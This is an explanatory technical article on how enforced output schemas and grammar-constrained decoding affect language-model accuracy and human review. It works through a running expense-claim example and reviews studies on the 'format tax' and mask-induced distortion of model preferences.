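# Enforced output schemas: their effects on model reasoning and on human review

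## What output schemas are and what they are meant to do for a reviewer

An output schema specifies which fields a language model's answer must contain, and the type and allowed values of each. A developer who wants a model to sort customer complaints might require each answer to consist of a category from a list of six, a date and a one-line summary. Most of the engineering around schemas serves programs, which cannot reliably parse prose, but people read the answers too. An accountant might approve payments that a model has proposed, a doctor might check a draft report, and an engineer might go through an automated system's log. A fixed format should make their work easier, but it may not, and it may also make the model reason worse.

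### From tokens to fields

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Modular's *Structured outputs*, a chapter of an engineering handbook, explains that at each step the model predicts how probable each possible next token is, and the software picks one and continues from there. The prompt is everything the model is given at the start: the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents that come with them.

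Many current models also write a reasoning trace, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, whether or not the user sees it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes a hidden trace as a scratchpad that the model fills before its visible output. A trace is not a transcript of the model's internal computation. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites earlier evidence that traces can misrepresent the factors that determined the answer.

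JSON is a plain-text notation for named values, and applications all over the world use it to exchange data. A companion notation, JSON Schema, describes which names and values a piece of JSON must have. Suppose a company uses a model to check expense claims. An employee claims 84 euros for a dinner on a business trip and attaches the receipt. The prompt contains the claim, the text of the receipt and the travel policy, and the model must return the amount, the rule it applied, the evidence, a decision and a confidence value. The schema could look like this:

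```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "amount":     {"type": "number"},
    "rule":       {"type": "string"},
    "evidence":   {"type": "string"},
    "decision":   {"type": "string", "enum": ["approve", "reject", "refer"]},
    "confidence": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["amount", "rule", "evidence", "decision", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A "string" is a piece of text. The "enum" entry is a closed list, so the decision has to be one of three words. The last two entries forbid the model to leave a field out or to add one. This answer is valid:

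```json
{
  "amount": 84.00,
  "rule": "4.2: meals while travelling, up to 60 euros per person per day",
  "evidence": "Receipt of 12 March, one dinner, two covers",
  "decision": "approve",
  "confidence": 0.9
}
```

A free-form answer, one for which nobody requests or enforces a format, might run as follows:

> The claim is for an 84-euro dinner on 12 March. Rule 4.2 allows 60 euros per person per day for meals while travelling. The receipt lists two covers, which puts the limit at 120 euros, so I would approve the claim, and I am fairly sure of that. But the claim does not name the second guest. If the guest was a client and not a colleague, the hospitality rule applies instead, and a manager had to agree to the dinner beforehand.

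The decision is the same in both versions. The prose also includes the step from 60 euros to 120 and a doubt about the second guest. The JSON includes a confidence number, which a program can use to sort a thousand claims. JSON Schema didn't require leaving out the doubt. The developer could have added a field for open questions, or the model could have mentioned the guest in the evidence field. But someone has to think of adding a field for open questions before a claim comes in that needs it.

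A schema of this sort controls only the form of an answer. An answer that cited the wrong rule and rejected the dinner would be just as valid. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Structured outputs*, warns that outputs which fit the schema "can still contain mistakes", and Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". Some schemas can also limit the values in an answer. OpenAI and Google both let a developer set a minimum and a maximum for a number. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent page for Claude, lists numeric ranges as unsupported, so a confidence of 90 would pass there unless the developer's own program caught it. A limit of this kind, which rules out answers known to be impossible for the task, is called a validity constraint. Real expense software uses such constraints. Instructor's *Extracting Receipt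 Data using GPT-4 and Python*, a tutorial for a software library, has the model list the items on a receipt along with the total, and then validates the total.

### Three strengths of structure

A format request is an instruction in the prompt to answer in a given format, but nothing forces the model to comply. The model may add a friendly sentence before the JSON, or write "84 euros" where the program expects a bare number. How often this happens depends heavily on the schema. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas and tested four models on a sample of the resulting tasks. GPT-4o did best, but 8% of its answers could not be parsed and 13% were JSON that broke the schema. Those schemas averaged some 35,000 characters, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the figures are a poor guide to how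 often a current model would fail with five fields to fill. A developer can also have a program check each answer and ask again after a failure, though each retry takes another model call.

With constrained decoding, software blocks every token that would break the required format at each step of generation, in effect setting its probability to zero. Once the model has written the name of the decision field, only tokens that can begin "approve", "reject" or "refer" remain. The output therefore fits the schema, except in a few cases that Anthropic lists: refusals on safety grounds, answers that hit the length limit, and values from a closed list that have the wrong capitalization. OpenAI's older "JSON mode" guarantees valid JSON but not the developer's particular fields.

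Constrained decoding is usually combined with a prompt that describes the expected format. Anthropic adds this description automatically, and Lee and colleagues left enforcement without format guidance out of their experiments because it produced incoherent text. Researchers who attribute a drop in accuracy to either the enforcement or the prompt therefore have to rule out the other.

Where the model reasons also matters. Anthropic enforces the schema only on the final answer, so a model can work through the dinner claim in its own words before it writes the five fields. In two-pass formatting, the model answers freely in one call, and a second call converts that answer into the schema. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) places two-pass formatting, format requests and constrained decoding on one scale of increasing strictness. A schema can also include the reasoning itself,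 as in OpenAI's example of a mathematics tutor, which has a separate field for each step of the solution. Anthropic, by contrast, cautions that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. The reviewer then reads an explanation that the model wrote for the record, which may differ from the trace.

Templates and checklists that people fill in are much older than enforced schemas, and they work differently. An auditor ticks off a list of procedures, and a pathologist writes a structured report, meaning a professional report in fixed fields. On paper, the auditor can still write "see note" across a box or staple a page to the back, so the form is about as strict as the institution that requires it. Some electronic forms are closer to enforced schemas because they will not save with an empty box. A person has also usually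 done much of the thinking before filling in the form, whereas a model without a separate reasoning trace does its visible reasoning in the tokens that the format restricts. Evidence from medicine and auditing may therefore apply better to the people who read forms than to the models that fill them in.

Enforced schemas are now common. Lee and colleagues call structured output the default interface between language models and software, and Google's documentation recommends it for data extraction, classification and agents, which are models that use other programs to carry out a task over many steps. Each time an agent uses another program, it makes a tool call, and each tool call has a schema. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. Without enforcement, the model might send the word "two", and the booking would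 fail.

The record of a call consists of its type, the tool's name and the inputs. These records are much of the evidence for anyone who later reviews what an agent did. If an agent had handled the dinner claim, its log might show a call to the payment system with a claim number and the amount, 84.00. The record would include the rule and the receipt only if someone had made them fields of the call.

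### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who argue that schemas "work" or "do harm" may have any of four things in mind.

| Outcome | In the expense example | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | The model picks the right rule and reaches the right decision | Accuracy against known answers |
| Completeness | The record has an amount, a rule, evidence, a decision and a confidence value | Share of required items that the record states, right or wrong |
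| Speed of finding | The reviewer can put a finger on the rule at once | Time taken to locate an item |
| Error detection | The reviewer notices that the rule is the wrong one | Detection rate: the share of errors actually present that the reviewer finds |

Completeness is the easiest of these to secure because software can enforce it, but for the same reason it is weak evidence of anything else. OpenAI's system requires a value for every field, so a developer who wants to permit a blank has to allow the value "null". If the receipt is an unreadable photograph and the schema does not allow null, the model still has to write something under "evidence". OpenAI warns that a model may invent content when the input does not suit the schema, and suggests instructing it to return empty values in that case. Without that precaution, the record can be complete but wrong, with no blank to alert the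 reviewer.

The detection rate covers only the errors a model actually makes, so it can fall even as the model makes fewer of them, if the remaining errors are harder to see. A format could also make the model err more often but make each error easier to notice. Lim and colleagues observe that a trace can be accurate and detailed and still leave a user unable to locate an error in it. In their study, they measured what readers understood, which errors they found and how far they trusted the answer, and separately recorded which formats the readers preferred.

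A layout that lets a reviewer find the rule and the amount in two seconds can improve the review or weaken it. The reviewer can use the time saved to open the receipt and count the diners, but may stop at the layout if two hundred claims are waiting. The outcome depends on the workload and on what the employer checks afterwards.

### The case for schemas and the case against

Programmers first made the case for schemas. Tam and colleagues report from their own experience that models stray from instructions in different ways, so code that reads one model's answers can break when a team switches to another. Schemas are also meant to help reviewers. Every claim has the same five items in the same places, so a reviewer can compare claims side by side and spot an empty evidence field more easily than a missing sentence. When the output names a rule, the reviewer can look it up. Software can also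 do part of the checking, for instance by sending every claim above 500 euros to a manager. This argument assumes that the format changes how an answer looks but not what the model concludes, which is the expectation that Lee and colleagues set out to test.

Critics reject the premise that a schema only packages the answer. If a model does part of its reasoning in the tokens it writes, then a format that leaves no room for working, or that puts the decision before the evidence, can change the answer. Even when the format leaves enough room, the model has to produce valid syntax and sound reasoning in the same text. Lee and colleagues call the resulting loss the format tax, defined as accuracy with free-form answers minus accuracy on the same tasks when a format is required. Critics also object to the effect on the reader, which the unnamed dinner guest illustrates. A schema has fields only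 for what its designer foresaw, and five filled fields look more finished than a hesitant paragraph. Lim and colleagues raise the possibility that structure obscures errors, or increases trust without increasing the amount of checking. The confidence value could do this, because a reviewer may take 0.9 for a measurement when nothing in the schema ties that number to how often the model is right.

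## How a decoder enforces a schema and what this does to the model's choices

Constrained decoding acts only on the probabilities from which the software picks each token, so we can work out much of its effect on an answer with simple arithmetic. The results partly support both sides of the dispute. Masking can distort the model's preferences among valid answers, but under certain conditions it cannot make the right answer less likely.

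### From schema to mask

The software first turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that generates every valid output and nothing else. For the expense claims, one rule would define the decision field as its name, a colon and one of the three words, and another would put the five fields between braces. *Structured Outputs Deep-dive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's description of its method from the feature's announcement, *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024). OpenAI converts the schema into a context-free grammar, whose rules can nest inside one another as JSON's braces do. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs*, explains that this conversion makes the first request with each new schema slow.

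*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how a program called an incremental parser applies the grammar as the model writes. At each step, the parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that may come next, and the software blocks the rest. A token may come next if at least one complete valid output begins with the text so far plus that token. This method requires the model's probability for every token in its vocabulary. In 2023, companies such as OpenAI did not give customers these probabilities, so outsiders could not enforce a grammar on those companies' models.

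Tokens rarely line up with the symbols of the grammar. If the model has written "re" in the decision field, the word is incomplete, and the decoder must allow "ject" and "fer" but not "turn". Checking the whole vocabulary against the grammar at every step would be slow, and *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) avoids much of that work by comparing the vocabulary with the grammar's symbols before decoding starts.

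Blocking tokens leaves probabilities that no longer add up to 1, so the software rescales them. If p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, and q(v) is the probability after masking, then at each step:

```
q(v) = p(v) / Z    if the grammar allows v
q(v) = 0           if it does not

Z = the sum of p(v) over all allowed tokens
```

Suppose the model is about to write the decision and gives "approve" a probability of 0.60, "refer" 0.15 and "reject" 0.05, with the remaining 0.20 on words outside the list, such as "pending". Z is then 0.80, and the three probabilities become 0.75, 0.1875 and 0.0625. "Approve" is still four times as likely as "refer".

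### What masking does to the model's preferences

At any single step, the mask changes the model's distribution as little as possible. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), a study of how field names influence answers, describes the masked distribution q as a projection of the original distribution p, meaning that q is the closest to p, by Kullback-Leibler divergence, of all distributions confined to the allowed tokens. The distortion builds up over several steps because the mask depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model was to reach one.

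Suppose the expense schema allows only two decisions, "approve in part" and "refer", because its designer forgot plain "approve". The model starts with "approve" with probability 0.9 and with "refer" with probability 0.1. After "approve", only 10% of its continuations are valid, because it usually stops there instead of adding "in part". After "refer", all of them are valid. Without a mask, the model would write "approve in part" with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "refer" with probability 0.1. Only 19% of its outputs would be valid, and slightly more than half of those would be "refer".

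The mask allows both first words, so it changes nothing at the first step, and 90% of outputs begin with "approve". At the next step, it blocks every ending except "in part".

| Output | No mask | Masking | Model's own preference among valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "approve in part" | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| "refer" | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| Anything invalid | 81% | 0% | 0% |

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "grammar-aligned decoding" for trying to sample from the last column. This approach keeps the model's relative probabilities for complete outputs and discards only the invalid ones. The simplest method is to let the model write freely, throw away each invalid output and try again. In the example, this takes about five attempts on average. With a strict grammar and long outputs, it can take too many attempts to be practical, and *Constrained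 Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) gives this inefficiency as the reason people developed constrained decoding.

Park and colleagues also demonstrated the distortion on a real model. When they prompted Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, about 90% of its outputs did end in 1. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the mask forced it to finish 00000, so only 30% of the outputs ended in 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same grammar to a hypothetical model that is equally likely to write 0 or 1 at each step. The grammar accepts 17 strings, so each should appear once in 17 times, but masking produces 00000 half the time.

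To sample from the model's own preferences token by token, the software would have to weight each allowed token by its prospects:

```
aligned probability of v  is proportional to  p(v) × c(v)

c(v) = the probability that the model, writing freely after v,
       would finish with a valid output
```

In the expense example, c is 0.1 for "approve" and 1 for "refer", so the weights are 0.09 and 0.10, which give the 47% and 53%. Masking in effect sets c to 1 for every allowed token. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking reproduces the model's preferences exactly if and only if c is the same for all allowed tokens at each step. If a model already nearly always follows the format, c is close to 1 everywhere and masking hardly distorts its choices.

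The distortion can also be large. Nie and colleagues measured it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outputs. The distance is 0.43 in the expense example. For Qwen3-8B, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 on small JSON languages with 3 to 24 valid strings and reached 0.996 on nested brackets. The bracket case is extreme because the model unaided would produce a valid string only about once in ten million attempts. The JSON languages are also far smaller than the set of outputs allowed by a schema with free-text fields, so these results show that the distortion occurs in JSON but are weak evidence of its usual size.

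Correcting it takes a lot of computation. Nie and colleagues prove that computing c exactly is #P-hard for context-free grammars in general, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. The algorithm of Park and colleagues, ASAp, approximates c by drawing many samples and recording how much probability led to dead ends. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp must encounter each kind of error before it can avoid it, so it becomes very slow when there are many. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model, once per grammar, to estimate c from the parser's state. Averaged across grammars, their method's divergence from the aligned distribution was four to five times lower than masking's, at no more than 1.25 times the running time, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask and trains the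 model under it, with rewards for complete outputs, so that the model can learn to choose well within the grammar.

It is less clear that the aligned distribution gives better answers. In the expense example, the model would have approved the claim nine times out of ten, so a reviewer might think "approve in part" closer to its unconstrained output than "refer", though the aligned distribution slightly favours "refer". Park and colleagues got mixed results when they had Mistral-7B write small programs, with 2,000 samples per problem. On one text-handling problem, ASAp gave 1,588 correct programs and masking gave 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely output, ASAp gave 69 and masking gave 363. Matching the model's own distribution helps when that distribution favours good answers and the algorithm has time to converge on it. It may also matter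 less than researchers in this area assume, since Lee and colleagues attribute only a small part of the format tax to the decoder.

### Why masking cannot make an allowed answer less likely

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compares masking with no masking while holding everything else constant, including the prompt and any reasoning the model has already written. There is one correct answer, and the grammar allows it.

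The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Masking divides each of those by the Z of its step. For any answer that the grammar allows, this means:

```
q(answer) = p(answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

T is the number of tokens in the answer. Each Z is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so it is at most 1, and it is above zero as long as the model assigns some probability to an allowed token. The product of the Zs is therefore also at most 1, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. If the model samples one answer at random, its expected accuracy equals that probability, so it cannot fall either. It rises whenever, at any step along the correct answer, the mask removes a token the model might have chosen.

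The table of the two decisions is consistent with this rule. If "approve in part" is correct, masking raises its probability from 9% to 90%. If "refer" is correct, its probability stays at 10%. Masking turns all of the invalid outputs, 81% of the total, into "approve in part". This distorts the model's preferences, but it does no harm by the standard of Nguyen and colleagues, because an invalid output was already wrong.

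The two results compare masking with different baselines. A developer who discards invalid outputs and retries with the same prompt is sampling from the aligned distribution, and would get "refer" 53% of the time. If "refer" is correct, masking does far worse than retrying, though no worse than asking once without a mask. A team therefore can't use the theorem to decide whether to replace its retry loop with constrained decoding.

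Both literatures study the same number, Z. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) defines a "projection tax" as the sum, over all steps, of how far masking moves the distribution. Each step adds −log Z, so a small Z means a large tax. But in the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, dividing by a small Z also raises the probability of a correct answer. A small Z means the mask is strongly overriding the model, and whether that helps depends on what the model would have written without the mask.

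### Where the guarantee stops

The proof treats the correct answer as a single string, and Nguyen and colleagues count a right answer as wrong if their program cannot extract it. They discuss models that wrap their JSON in a Markdown code fence, a pair of marker lines that make text display as code. Suppose a model does this in 80% of its answers and is right in 90% of those, but is right in only 60% of the answers it writes as bare JSON. A grader who ignores the fence measures 84% accuracy, while a strict grader, who accepts only bare answers, measures 12%. If a mask forbids the fence, every answer is bare and both graders measure 60%, which is 24 points lower than before for the lenient grader and 48 points higher for the strict one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption fails if the grader accepts fenced answers but the grammar does not allow them.

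The argument also extends to several correct phrasings if the grammar allows all of them, because none becomes less likely. The strings ending in 1 could drop from 90% to 30% without contradicting the theorem because most of the strings that satisfied the prompt had a length other than five, and the grammar excluded them. Excluding the expected words also lowered accuracy, which fell by 6 to 9 percentage points when Nguyen and colleagues asked for "Positive" or "Negative" as the verdict on a film review but let the decoder produce only synonyms.

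Computer programs are a harder case because countless different programs can solve one task. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) tested a TypeScript mask that wrongly rejects some legitimate code, such as a function that refers to something defined later in the file. Qwen-2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of tasks without the mask and 72.3% with it. In a separate experiment with a grammar that rejected no legitimate syntax, masking improved on unconstrained generation, slightly for a large model and by up to 54% for a small one. Both results fit the theorem. The models are old, but an incomplete grammar can also hurt newer ones.

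Biagiola and colleagues also found that the mask could push a model into text so unlikely that it ran out of time or tokens. Sanders, in the comment that Willison quotes, warns that failures under enforcement are "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid output. Such loops replace other outputs, some of which would have been short, obviously broken and quick to retry, but they don't make the correct string any less probable.

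The proof also assumes that the reasoning stays fixed, but many schemas change it. If the schema has a field for the working, the mask restricts the working as well as the answer. Say a model goes through a claim line by line in 70% of runs and is then right 90% of the time, and otherwise jumps to a decision and is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is 78%. A format with no room for the line-by-line working would lower that to 50%, and a format that required such working might raise it to 90%. This is why Nguyen and colleagues call the effect indeterminate when a constraint keeps some good lines of reasoning and removes others. A developer who adds a description of the format to the prompt also changes p before the decoder masks anything, and the theorem doesn't cover that change.

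Finally, the proof concerns random sampling, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their experiments with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Masking can't spoil a correct, allowed answer there either, but for a different reason. If the most probable token is allowed at every step, it remains the most probable after masking. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) states this as a general property of sound constrained decoders, which leave a valid deterministic output unchanged. But greedy decoding lacks the guaranteed gain, because masking can make the right answer more probable without making it the most probable. In the expense example, greedy decoding gives a bare "approve" without the mask and "approve in part" with it. If the claim should have gone to a manager, both answers are wrong, but a program would reject only the bare "approve".

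Masking can also change the result of a vote among many samples. Out of 100 free outputs, about 10 would be "refer", 9 "approve in part" and 81 invalid, so "refer" would narrowly win among the valid ones more often than not. Out of 100 masked outputs, about 90 would be "approve in part". If "refer" is correct, the masked vote would almost always be wrong, even though each masked sample is as likely to be right as each free one.

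### What a model can compute when it has no room to reason

Banerjee and colleagues proved a theorem about output formats that leave no room for working. A model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a model that may only write "yes" or "no" must answer in one pass, however long the question is. Suppose an expense policy lets managers delegate their authority to sign, and someone asks whether a chain of delegations leads from the finance director to the person who signed a claim. The answer is easy to see with a handful of managers, but the chain can grow with the company while the number of layers stays the same.

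This problem is called st-connectivity, and it consists of deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a path from point s to point t. Banerjee and colleagues build on earlier work showing that a constant-depth circuit can reproduce a single pass of such a model. The circuit consists of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, and the problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. If the grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, the longest has a fixed length, which limits the model to a fixed maximum number of passes, so a circuit of this type can compute its whole output. St-connectivity is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with very little memory. Unless TC⁰ and NL are the same, which few theorists believe, no model of this type can solve st-connectivity in general under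 a finite output grammar.

The limit does not apply to a model that can write at length. For any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, some language model can simulate it by writing out one step per token. Banerjee and colleagues show that a grammar can preserve this ability if it allows free reasoning before the answer and restricts only the answer.

The mask is not really the cause of the limit, since a model that immediately answers "yes" or "no" without a mask faces the same one. The theorem is also compatible with the result of Nguyen and colleagues, who hold the reasoning fixed, whereas Banerjee and colleagues compare a model that can write out its reasoning with one that cannot.

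For schemas with a free-text reasoning field, the theorem implies much less than debates about "structured output" might suggest. Such a field can hold text of any length, so the set of valid outputs is infinite, and Banerjee and colleagues state that they proved the limit only for finite sets. The field helps only if it comes before the answer. In the expense schema, the model writes the rule and the evidence before the decision, so it can do some of its reasoning there. If the decision came first, the model would have to settle it in a fixed number of passes, and no later explanation could change it. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reasons freely before the schema takes effect, as Anthropic's system allows.

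The positive half of the theorem shows only that a suitable model exists, and the proof builds one specially to imitate a given machine. A commercial model with a reasoning field has the room it needs, but it may use that room badly, or reason worse inside quotation marks than in ordinary prose. The theorem also describes what happens as questions grow without bound and doesn't give a size at which a particular model will start to fail, so a yes-or-no schema may work well enough for a small question like the 84-euro dinner.

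## How much accuracy models lose when they reason inside a format, and why

Published estimates of the accuracy loss from reasoning inside a format range from zero to more than 30 percentage points, and researchers disagree about whether the format request or the decoder that enforces it causes the loss. The debate began in 2024 with experiments on models that are now obsolete. The flaws in those experiments still matter because later studies either corrected or repeated them.

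### The 2024 dispute

Tam and colleagues tested five models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3-8B, on three reasoning tasks: solving grade-school math word problems (GSM8K), joining the last letters of several names (Last Letter), and working out where things end up after a series of swaps (Shuffled Objects). The formats had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Accuracy was usually highest in free-form answers, lower when the prompt requested a format, and lowest in JSON mode. On classification tasks, however, JSON mode sometimes helped.

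On GSM8K, accuracy fell sharply even when nothing enforced the format. Llama-3-8B solved 75% of the problems in free-form text, 65% when the prompt asked for JSON of any kind, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76%, 75% and 49% in the same three conditions. Claude 3 Haiku fell furthest, from 87% in free-form text to 23% with specified fields, but Tam and colleagues report that 60% of its JSON answers on GSM8K failed to parse, so broken JSON rather than bad arithmetic probably explains most of the drop. GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost no parsing failures, so its loss needs another explanation.

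The reply came from .txt, a company that sells constrained-decoding software. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt examined the recorded outputs and found that the prompts differed between conditions. On Last Letter, the free-form prompt specified how the answer should look. A JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool", but it named no tool and mentioned neither JSON nor any fields. Llama-3-8B scored below 10% on this task in JSON mode and about 70% in free-form text. Tam and colleagues had also noticed that GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote the answer field before the reasoning field on Last Letter, so it answered before doing any reasoning.

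Kurt also objected to the use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract the answer from each output. On one batch of free-form outputs, this method gave an accuracy of 57%, a strict text pattern gave 35%, and a more forgiving pattern gave 61%. The 26-point difference between the two patterns is larger than many of the effects in dispute.

When Kurt reran the tasks on Llama-3-8B with better prompts, enforcement scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on Last Letter and 44% against 41% on Shuffled Objects. He concluded that structured generation clearly does not hurt performance, but the reruns are too limited to support that. They cover one model, and the four-point gap on Last Letter's 150 questions amounts to six answers. Both Last Letter figures also come from a prompt that asked for JSON, so they compare enforcing a format with only requesting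 it, not with free-form answers. The enforced version also allowed only answers of four capital letters, a validity constraint that gives the model some help with the task.

Later work has upheld both complaints about method. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with and without enforcement, keeping the prompt and expected format the same, and found that enforcement matched or improved accuracy. But they also confirmed that models often do worse when they reason inside JSON than when they reason freely first. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 77% on Last Letter inside JSON, and 90% when it reasoned freely and a second call extracted the answer. However, the JSON figure had a standard deviation of 27 points across three wordings of the task, so at least one wording must have scored far below the average, and the older Qwen3-8B did better inside JSON than outside it. The loss that Tam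 and colleagues reported therefore had some basis, although their experiments could not show its cause.

### Separating the request from the decoder

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues published an experiment on the source of the accuracy loss. They tested six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and four small commercial ones. The questions came from MATH-500 (500 competition problems), GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions) and ZebraLogic (500 logic puzzles of the "who lives in the green house" kind). Each model answered in free-form text and in four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and the typesetting language LaTeX. Every format had a place for reasoning before the answer. In the main runs, the models did not write a separate reasoning trace beforehand.

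Each format had three prompts, which contained a formal description, worked examples, or both. Each prompt ran once with constrained decoding, which enforces the format, and once without. Comparing free-form answers with unenforced formatted answers shows how much accuracy is lost by requesting the format, and comparing unenforced with enforced answers to the same prompt shows how much is lost by enforcing it.

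Lee and colleagues compared formatted answers with free-form ones across six open models, three tasks, four formats and two decoder settings, for a total of 144 comparisons. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the questions that a model got right in one condition and wrong in the other. Accuracy was significantly worse with a format in 72 comparisons and significantly better in 4. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between the two directions. Of the 72 losses, 40 were on mathematics, 26 on logic puzzles and 6 on science, where the smaller number of questions also makes an effect harder to detect.

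Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with the decoder lowered accuracy by 1.6. Fuller prompts did not remove the loss. With prompts that included both a description and examples, 39 of 72 combinations of model, task and format showed a significant effect, and 36 of those showed it before any enforcement.

These averages cover four formats, and most developers need only JSON. The results for JSON on mathematics look rather different:

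| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt requests JSON | Change when the decoder also enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.2% | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 |
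| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% | +2.1 | +4.7 |

Across the six open models, accuracy falls by an average of 6.6 points when the prompt only requests JSON and by 11.0 points when the decoder enforces it. Enforcement therefore accounts for about two fifths of the loss in this case, more than the overall averages suggest. This may be because JSON strings cannot contain plain line breaks and give the backslash a special meaning, while written mathematics uses both often. A model that is only asked for JSON can write its working in the usual way and produce slightly invalid JSON, but under enforcement it has to write the working differently.

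The measured effect of enforcement also depends on how answers are scored. Lee and colleagues wanted to measure reasoning, so they counted an answer as right if they could find it in the output, even if the format was broken. Without enforcement, 57.3% of answers were right and 55.7% of outputs were valid. With enforcement, 55.7% of answers were right and 92.2% of outputs were valid. A company whose software rejects invalid output can only use answers that are both right and valid. If right answers were spread evenly over valid and invalid outputs, about 32% of outputs would be both without enforcement, and about 51% with it. Enforcement can therefore be well worth using even when it slightly reduces reasoning accuracy.

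Their mathematics scores also depend on the grader. They first used a fixed-rule program and measured an average loss of 10.1 points, but many of the apparent errors were correct answers that the program could not parse, especially in Markdown. When they switched to a language model as judge, the loss shrank to 6.6 points. Strict parsing had therefore lowered the scores of formatted answers, whereas Kurt had suspected that generous parsing favoured free-form text. The science questions and logic puzzles needed no such judge because their answers are single letters, and the losses on the logic puzzles leave little doubt that the effect is more than a scoring error.

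When asked to use a format, the three newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or no accuracy. Averaged over tasks and formats, they gained 1.2 to 2.5 points, mostly on logic puzzles, while GPT-5 nano, the oldest of the four, lost 5.2. Enforcing JSON did not harm the newer three, but enforcing other formats severely reduced GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy. It lost 59 points on mathematics in enforced XML because it filled the answer field with placeholders. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it only for enforced JSON.

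It is unclear why these models resist the tax, since their developers do not disclose how they trained them. Training probably matters. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 earlier models and found that base models, which have only learned to continue text, often gained from constrained decoding, while models trained further to follow instructions often lost accuracy on tasks that required them to generate text.

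The loss also appears in tasks with no single right answer. Lee and colleagues also had five models write essays, letters and similar pieces, and another model graded the quality. Asking for LaTeX lowered the scores by between 5 and 16 points out of 100. To check whether the grader simply disliked the markup, they removed it and had the plain text graded again, but the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the writing itself was worse, though a model's grade is weaker evidence than a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

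### Whether formats shorten the reasoning

Lee and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter answers. A model asked for JSON tends to write less, so it also reasons less if it reasons in the text it writes. They compared about 110,000 pairs of free-form and formatted answers, with both answers in a pair coming from the same model and responding to the same question. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens.

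Among questions that a model had answered correctly in free-form text, the formatted answer was wrong least often when the two answers were about equally long. When the formatted answer was far shorter or far longer, it was wrong more than 40% of the time. The pattern was nearly identical with and without constrained decoding, which supports the view that asking for a format, rather than restricting which tokens the model can produce, changes how the model works through a problem.

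The evidence is limited because it rests on one answer per question, sampled with a fair amount of randomness. A model would have got some questions right on one attempt and wrong on the next, even in the same format. This would happen most often on hard questions, which also tend to draw long free-form answers, the ones with the most room for shortening. Difficulty could therefore explain part of the pattern. Errors were also just as common when the format made answers much longer, which we would not expect if formats caused errors simply by cutting out the model's working.

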